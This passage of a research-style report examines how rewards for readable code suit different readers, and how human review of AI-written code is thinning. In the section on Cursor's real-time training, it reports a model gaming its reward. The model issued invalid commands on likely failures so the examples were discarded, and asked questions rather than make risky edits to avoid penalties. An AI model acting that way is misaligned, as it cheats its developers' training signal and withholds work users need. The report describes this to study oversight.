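Like NATURALIZE, a reward of this kind also favors the project's bad habits. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, train a model to complete lines of code and reward it mainly with

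*(1 + match of the names) × closeness of the text*

Closeness falls as more characters have to change to turn the model's line into the project's. The name match is an F1 score that compares the names in the two lines. Suppose the project's line is "res = fold_open(orders)". A model that copies it scores (1 + 1) × 1, or 2. A model that writes "unpaid_total = fold_open(orders)" has two of three names right, so its name match is 0.67. Its line differs in 12 of 32 characters, so its closeness would be about 0.63 and the product about 1.04. Using the clearer name lowers the reward by almost half.

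Both systems train one model on many projects, with a reward that teaches it to continue the code surrounding the gap. That suits a coding agent, which may work on dozens of repositories, but the agent can only follow conventions it can see. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) argues that agents fit project conventions poorly because they learn from codebases whose conventions conflict and can't infer a project's own patterns from limited context.

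Developers could also reward a model whenever maintainers merge its change, but a merge is weak evidence of readability. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant predictor of whether projects merged pull requests (proposed changes), both for people and for AI agents. The reward may therefore favor a trusted contributor's obscure function over a stranger's clear one.

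Merged changes are used more often as examples to imitate than as a reward. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub and trained a model on about two million of them. They discarded unmerged ones, which would have shown what maintainers reject, and limited each project to 2,000 examples. The model solved 12 to 14 percentage points more tasks on a benchmark of real software issues than an ordinary version of the same model, but it could learn little about any one project's habits from an average of about 45 changes per project.

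Merged changes also show only finished work. GitHub first used its own internal pull requests to train a model that predicts programmers' next edits. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested no edit, and performed worse than an ordinary language model.

CodeMentor, a system by Nashaat and Miller, comes closest to a reward from a single organization. It adapts a language model with the organization's own data and then uses expert feedback as the reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025). But its tasks are in code review, such as writing review comments and revising code in response to them. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) reward a model for comments that resemble those of human reviewers, or that lead a second model to make the right edit.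 They train only the model that writes the comments, not the one that edits the code.

### A reward for one reviewer

The simplest signal from one person is whether they accept a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The assistant reports a success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and a failure if the user does something else or waits ten seconds. These reports are the reward, so the experiment needs no separate reward model.

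In ten seconds a developer can see whether a line looks right, but often can't check what it does. Acceptance also depends on more than the code. When the Microsoft teams stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals per user fell by 22.4% although the model had not changed. Their final upgrade, which combined a new model with changes to the editor, reduced dismissals by only 10.06%, and the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A reward based on dismissals would therefore partly measure timing and presentation.

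*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Edits by a model trained this way stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier model's, and users sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The model also learned to avoid penalties without writing better code. Cursor discarded examples with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

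Jackson and colleagues argue that real users limit this kind of cheating, since people who need working code complain when they don't get it. That is convincing for missing edits, which anyone can see, but less so for readability. Readers who misunderstand a method often don't notice, as in Scalabrino and colleagues' study, so they have no reason to complain.

Cursor still trains a single model on reactions from all its users, though Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organizations. A version for one reviewer would have far less data, and the signal is so noisy that Cursor uses billions of tokens from its users for each update. If a reviewer prefers helpers to loops in 60% of choices, it takes about 100 choices for that rate to be two standard errors above chance. Each further habit, such as a taste for comments or short functions, would take about another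 100.

Reviewers also change jobs. Suppose a regular reviews all the code, so the model learns to write A. If an outsider later takes over, A's rating falls from 5 to 2, while B's would have stayed at 4. Over the life of the code, A is better only if the chance that the next reader is an outsider is less than one third. A project with high turnover should therefore train for a wider group than its present reviewers, even if only its own team's ratings matter.

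### Training or instructions

Developers can also write a project's conventions in a file and give it to the model when it starts work, instead of training the model on them. They can then change a rule by editing the file, and people can read the rules and argue about them.

In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write its own instructions from a project's history. The agent attempted 24 past changes without seeing the real solutions, then compared its work with the experts' and noted the differences. In the best of four setups, its patches for seven later tasks were on average 69% longer than the experts' with these notes and 159% longer without them. The agent seems to have learned from the notes which existing code to reuse.

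The notes did not improve the style of the patches. In the setup for which Li and colleagues report separate scores, two language models preferred the style of patches without notes in 38% of comparisons and patches with notes in 27%. The test covered only seven tasks from one internal project, and no maintainer judged the patches, so it can't settle the question. But the result fits Dang and colleagues' finding that agents already followed most style rules without being given them.

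Instructions work only if the model follows them, and Zhou and colleagues found that agents followed them more often when a program checked their work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* similarly recommends connecting agents to tools that check a project's formatting and structure before anyone sees the change.

Another approach is to adjust the model's internal activity while it writes. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, argue that no single standard of readability can satisfy all users. They give a model a few dozen contrasting examples, such as code with many comments and code with few, and find the direction in which its internal activity differs between them. Adding that direction as the model writes makes comments more likely, and a user can choose how strongly to add it. Gao and colleagues do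 the same for naming and for simple control flow, and they keep the three directions at right angles to limit interference. Different readers can therefore have different settings without retraining, but a user who finds "fold_open" obscure can't use these settings to get that name explained.

A developer could combine training with instructions by putting a project's rules in the prompt and rewarding the model for following them, using rules from many projects so that it learns to follow whichever set it receives. The compliance rate from He and colleagues' experiment could serve as the reward. None of the systems above does this. Masud and colleagues' survey covers five kinds of signal (execution, coverage, similarity, retrieval and preference), none of which is compliance with a project's rules. The survey ends in December 2025, so a newer experiment may exist.

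The prompt could also describe the reader. In the example, the model would then learn to write A for regulars and B for outsiders, and the mean rating would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4, or 4.6, compared with 4.0 for the better single version. But a repository stores one version of each function, and both groups read it. Describing the reader therefore helps with private scripts and with explanations that a model writes on request, but not with shared code.

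For shared code, the model may do better than either of the first two versions by calling the helper and adding a comment describing what it returns. If the regulars still gave this version a 5, the outsiders would only have to rate it above 2.5 for its mean to beat B's. A reward model trained only on ratings of A and B can't show whether the two groups would rate it that way, so the ratings should include versions written to suit both.

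## Human review of AI-written code when readers differ

At least three kinds of people may have to read a function that an AI system wrote. A reviewer decides whether the project should accept it. A maintainer returns to it months later to fix or extend it. An outside auditor, such as a security specialist, checks whether the software does what its owners claim. These readers know different things, so a training reward that helps one of them may not help the others.

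| Reader | Pooled reward | Repository-specific reward | Reviewer-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Clear in general, but may ignore the project's helpers and habits | Resembles code the reviewer already knows | Suits this reviewer best |
| Maintainer | Helps most if the maintainer is new | Helps once the maintainer has learned the conventions | Helps only if the maintainer shares the reviewer's taste |
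| Auditor | Readable with the least preparation | The auditor has to learn the conventions first | Follows the taste of someone the auditor may never have met |

These are predictions from the evidence on expertise and conventions, not measurements. Whether a helper saves an auditor time also depends on how much code the auditor reads. Suppose an auditor needs three minutes to look up the helper "fold_open", and a plain loop takes half a minute longer to read than a call to a helper the auditor knows. The helper slows down an auditor who checks one function, but it saves time for one who reads more than six functions that use it.

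Training a model to satisfy one reviewer also weakens that reviewer's approval as evidence that the code is sound, because training removes the faults they notice and leaves the ones they miss. A maintainer or auditor with different blind spots could still find some of the remaining faults.

### Google's certification

Google tries to make its readers more alike through a process it calls "readability", which certifies engineers in individual programming languages. According to *Knowledge Sharing*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, the process began when Craig Silverstein, one of the company's first employees, went through every new hire's first major piece of code with them line by line.

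Today every change needs the approval of someone with the certificate for its language, except for code with a short expected life, such as experiments. To earn a certificate, an engineer sends ordinary changes to a central group of volunteer reviewers, who make up 1% to 2% of Google's engineers. The reviewers comment on idioms, structure, choice of libraries, documentation and tests, and cite the guideline behind each comment. The comments become fewer as the engineer learns, until the reviewers grant the certificate. The engineer can then give this approval to other people's changes and no longer needs it for their own.

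The standard applies only within Google, but tens of thousands of engineers share it. An engineer who changes teams finds code that looks familiar and can concentrate on what it does. Because reviewers work across the company, engineers have to write for people who don't know their project. Google wants programs to check details such as stray spaces so that reviewers can spend more time on whether an outsider would understand the code.

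Jaspan, in *Measuring Engineering Productivity*, describes how Google tested whether the process was worthwhile. The teams responsible for C++ and Java promised to abolish it if it was not. The researchers surveyed engineers who had just earned the certificate, added questions to a quarterly survey of engineers, and used logs to measure how long changes took to pass review. Most engineers who finished the process found it worthwhile and said they had learned from it. Changes by certified authors took significantly less time to review and submit, even after the researchers controlled for the author's time at Google and for the extra review rounds that uncertified authors need.

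The evaluation is better evidence about speed and satisfaction than about understanding. Jaspan acknowledges that the survey left out everyone who gave up, and that people who have just succeeded may feel unusually positive. The researchers also thought no measure of code quality was good enough to use, so they asked engineers to rate the quality of their own code. Reviewers may have been faster because the code was clearer, or because they trusted a certified author and read less carefully.

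The certification process takes a lot of time and effort. Teams without a certified member have to find an approver elsewhere. DZone's *What it takes to get certified to review code* describes a team that had to ask other teams to review its JavaScript before releasing it. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that mentors find the work monotonous and have to master hundreds of changing rules. Some engineers called the process a hazing ritual.

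Modern Descartes' *Readability* (2023), by a former Google mentor, describes an early review in which he submitted a small improvement to a former intern's research code and the reviewer criticised the entire file. He estimates that the episode cost Google about $5,000 in lost time. He still valued the mentoring and recommends that other companies copy it, but without the rule that blocks uncertified changes.

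### Certification when a model writes the code

By April 2026, 75% of Google's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, according to Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports a 25% share for 2024. It isn't clear whether Google has changed the certification rules for this code.

Under the book's rules, a certified engineer who submits a model's code as their own work needs no one else to approve its style and idiom. A colleague must still review the change but need not be certified. The rule assumes that the certified author wrote the code to Google's standard, but if a model wrote it, the author may only have skimmed it.

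Review also becomes less useful as mentoring. Engineers who have to fix their own confusing functions learn to avoid the mistake, but those who pass the reviewer's comment to a model may not. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a report that Google's developers used machine-generated edits to resolve 7.5% of reviewers' comments.

Automation can also take over some of the mentors' work. Google's AutoCommenter finds violations of the company's best practices. According to DX's *Using AI to encourage best practices in the code review process*, it underlines them in the editor and comments on them during review, with a link to the relevant guideline. This helps with written rules. Judging whether a stranger would understand a function is harder to automate, and Google wants its human reviewers to concentrate on that. The number of reviewers grows with the number of engineers, but agents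 add code without adding engineers.

### What familiarity gives a reviewer

The former mentor's account also shows how much practice can matter. At first, each change took him well over an hour, at about one line per minute. He didn't know the codebase, its conventions or the purpose of the work. Several months later, he was ten times faster and could often tell within minutes why the code looked as it did.

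The changes came from teams all over Google, so he can't have become familiar with each project. He probably learned the company's conventions, the usual reasons for departing from them, and how to review code. This suggests that a shared standard can help readers with code they have never seen, though the evidence is one person's recollection.

Outsiders can also use some of an insider's knowledge. In *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) recorded where experts looked while working out how a codebase functioned, then displayed this in the code editor of novices new to it. In an experiment with 40 novices, those with the display went through the files in an order closer to the experts', and there were signs that they needed less time and effort. Part of the insiders' advantage may therefore be knowing where to look, and a project could give auditors that knowledge without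 rewriting any code.

### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached that goal in the tenth month, when AI systems wrote about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

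| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes roughly tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

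For many changes, the maintainer may be the first person other than the author to read the code closely, and even the author may not have done so. A project's future readers therefore matter more in choosing a reward. Approvals also become weaker training data, because an approval without a comment could mean that the code was clear or that the reviewer had many other changes to review.

AI authorship doesn't seem to directly cause the lighter review. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites another study, of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. Reviewers probably read less mainly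 because there is more code to read. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, reports the same bottleneck on a team at Google.

The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, and after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and a function that is hard to understand may not cause one until someone has to modify it.

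*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review in the public repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few very active contributors may therefore account for most of the gap. Among contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

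### The same agents in different repositories

If readability depended heavily on local conventions, agents' code should pass review more easily in some projects than in others. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) measured how long agents' pull requests waited before a person or an automatic rule merged or closed them. Across 392 public repositories, differences between repositories accounted for 39% of the variation in waiting time, even after adjusting for the size of the change, the agent, and project features such as popularity and language.

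People's pull requests also wait longer in some projects than in others, so Russo compared agents' and people's pull requests in 280 of the repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long as in an average repository for an agent's pull request and 2.2 times as long for a person's. Rejection followed the same pattern.

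This fits the relative view, but waiting time is a poor measure of reading. More than half of the merged agent pull requests in the wider data set were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time to study a change. Agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as people's to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment (9.6% against 2.9%). Repositories may just differ in how freely they let developers merge what their agents produce.

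Two of Russo's other results make readability a less likely explanation. Hard-to-read code should provoke more discussion, but the number of review rounds and comments did not vary detectably more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's. The size of pull requests, which authors determine before review, also depended more on the repository when agents wrote them. Part of the difference may therefore exist before anyone reads the code.

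Instructions for agents explained almost none of the variation. Just over half of the repositories had a file such as AGENTS.md, and only 7 of 316 stated a policy on contributions from agents. The pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

### Similar scores, different faults

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared code written by people and by five language models on 2,735 Python tasks. The tasks came from open-source projects and from LeetCode, a website of programming problems. The human solutions dated from before 2022, when hardly anyone wrote code with language models. Ye and colleagues built a readability model, which gave the human and AI-written code similar scores overall.

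The faults differed, however. Code from the language models more often had needlessly complex structures, comments that repeated what the code already made clear, and calls to unfamiliar APIs. Prompts that included a style description or other constraints were associated with only modestly better scores.

A program gave the equal scores, so they don't show that people find the two kinds of code equally easy to read. Even a perfect pooled score could hide a difference that matters in review. A reviewer who has spent years looking for cryptic names and untidy layout may find neither in a model's code, and overlook a library call whose behavior they don't know. How serious that is depends on the reader, as with the Android code in Scalabrino and colleagues' study. The tasks were also self-contained, so the comparison can't show how well the code would fit into a project.

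Language models may also impose their own style. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java snippets for readability five times in a row. The model made large changes at first, such as renaming variables, splitting up methods and removing comments, and then the code stabilized. This happened even when the researchers had first replaced the names with meaningless ones or deleted the comments.

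If many projects use the same model to tidy their code, they may end up sharing a style that no group of readers chose. Programmers could get used to it, and a newcomer or auditor would then find every project more familiar. But Peitek and colleagues warn that the rewriting can remove comments that people need. A deleted comment that explained why a project handles an unusual case is hard to reconstruct.

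### Does conventional code help reviewers catch faults?

The argument for conventional code is that unusual lines stand out. For instance, the advanced programmers in Soloway and Ehrlich's study slowed down when a line in a square-root program conflicted with the usual pattern. A reviewer of uniform code can save careful reading for the few lines that need it.

But a fault in a line that looks ordinary may get no attention. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to examine a change thoroughly when it didn't resemble the project's existing code. This supports both arguments, since reviewers noticed the unusual changes and presumably spent less effort on the rest. Whether this is a good use of their time depends on how often faulty changes look unusual.

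When people write the code, unusual style and faults often occur together, because newcomers tend to break conventions and also make more mistakes. Training a model to match a codebase's style could weaken this link. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a fault. Before training, 60% of the faulty changes and 20% of the sound ones look unusual. After training, only 10% of each do, and the number of faults is the same, so an unusual appearance no longer helps reviewers find the faulty changes.

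| | Unusual-looking changes | Faults among them | Faults in ordinary-looking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before style training | 240 | 60 | 40 |
| After style training | 100 | 10 | 90 |

A reviewer who inspects all the unusual changes, and finds every fault in them, catches 60 faults before style training and 10 afterwards. If the reviewer uses the time saved to inspect 140 of the ordinary-looking changes, they catch about 14 more, for a total of about 24. The total number of faults after training would have to be half as large for the number missed to return to about 40.

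The numbers are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. A style reward removes a warning sign, so reviewers need other ways to decide where to look. For example, they could closely read all code that handles payments or permissions, however ordinary it looks.

There is some direct evidence that programmers trust plausible code too easily. Students in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave quick wrong answers when a function's names were misleading. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports the problem in its title for assertions, the lines in a test that state what result the code should produce. A wrong assertion can look just like a correct one. Neither study compares conventional and unconventional versions of the same faulty code in a real review, as a direct test of the two arguments would.

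### Code that language models find easy

A language model can read thousands of versions of a function overnight, so developers may want to use models as readers. People and models have some needs in common. Peitek and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which models relied heavily on meaningful names, as many people do, and did poorly when the names were obscured.

But code can be easy for a model to interpret for reasons that don't apply to people. An obscure library may have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, while the maintainer has never used it. The redundant comments and unfamiliar calls that Ye and colleagues found may not make code harder for a model to interpret, particularly one that tends to write the same way.

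How well AI ratings match human judgment also varies between groups of readers. In Wang and Barr's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human ratings of AI-written code much better than it matched the ratings by Buse and Weimer's students. An AI review of 84% of a company's changes may catch many faults, but it can't show that the company's own engineers understand the code.

### A test of oversight

A better test would use readers who took no part in training the reward. Researchers would take, say, 40 changes to one project and have models write four versions of each, one without a readability reward and one after training with each of the three kinds. All versions would pass the project's tests. The researchers would then plant a defect in all four versions of half the changes, making sure the tests still pass.

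A test of human review should include some defects that break a convention and some that look ordinary. The tiktoken patch from RepoNorm's tests, which skipped a repair step, is a good example of a defect that looks ordinary. If a reward helps readers find only the defects that break conventions, it may make them worse at finding the others.

The readers should include regular contributors to the project, experienced programmers who have never seen it, and professional auditors. Each reader would have a fixed time limit and see only one version of a change, because someone who has read one version would recognise the defect in another. They would approve or reject the change and mark any line that seems wrong. They would then predict what the code returns for a few inputs, the task that worked best in Arvan and colleagues' study, and state how confident they are. Some changes should have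 no defects, since a reader could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Researchers could also track readers' eyes to learn whether someone who missed a fault had looked at the faulty line. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) used eye tracking to study how people inspect code from GitHub Copilot.

The results have to be separate for each group. Suppose a repository-specific reward had this effect:

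| Readers | Defects found without the reward | Defects found with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars (60% of readers) | 60% | 70% |
| Outsiders (40% of readers) | 50% | 35% |
| All readers | 56% | 56% |

The overall figure doesn't change, although outsiders now miss almost two thirds of the defects. To reliably detect a drop from 50% to 35% in the share of defects outsiders catch, researchers would need about 170 outsider readings of defective changes for each version. If each outsider read five defective changes per version, the study would need 34 outsiders, and somewhat more in practice because each person's results tend to be similar.

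Readers in an experiment probably expect defects and look harder than they would on a busy afternoon, so the detection rates would be too high. The differences between rewards would be more informative, but they could change when people are tired or rushed. A company could check this by getting its reviewers' general consent, planting a few harmless defects in its normal review queue, and removing them before release.

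Developers should decide before the test how large a loss they would accept for any one group. If regulars gained but auditors lost more than that limit, a project could still use the reward for code that only its own team reads. For code that auditors must check, it could train with a broader reward, or give auditors a guide to the project's helpers and repeat the test.
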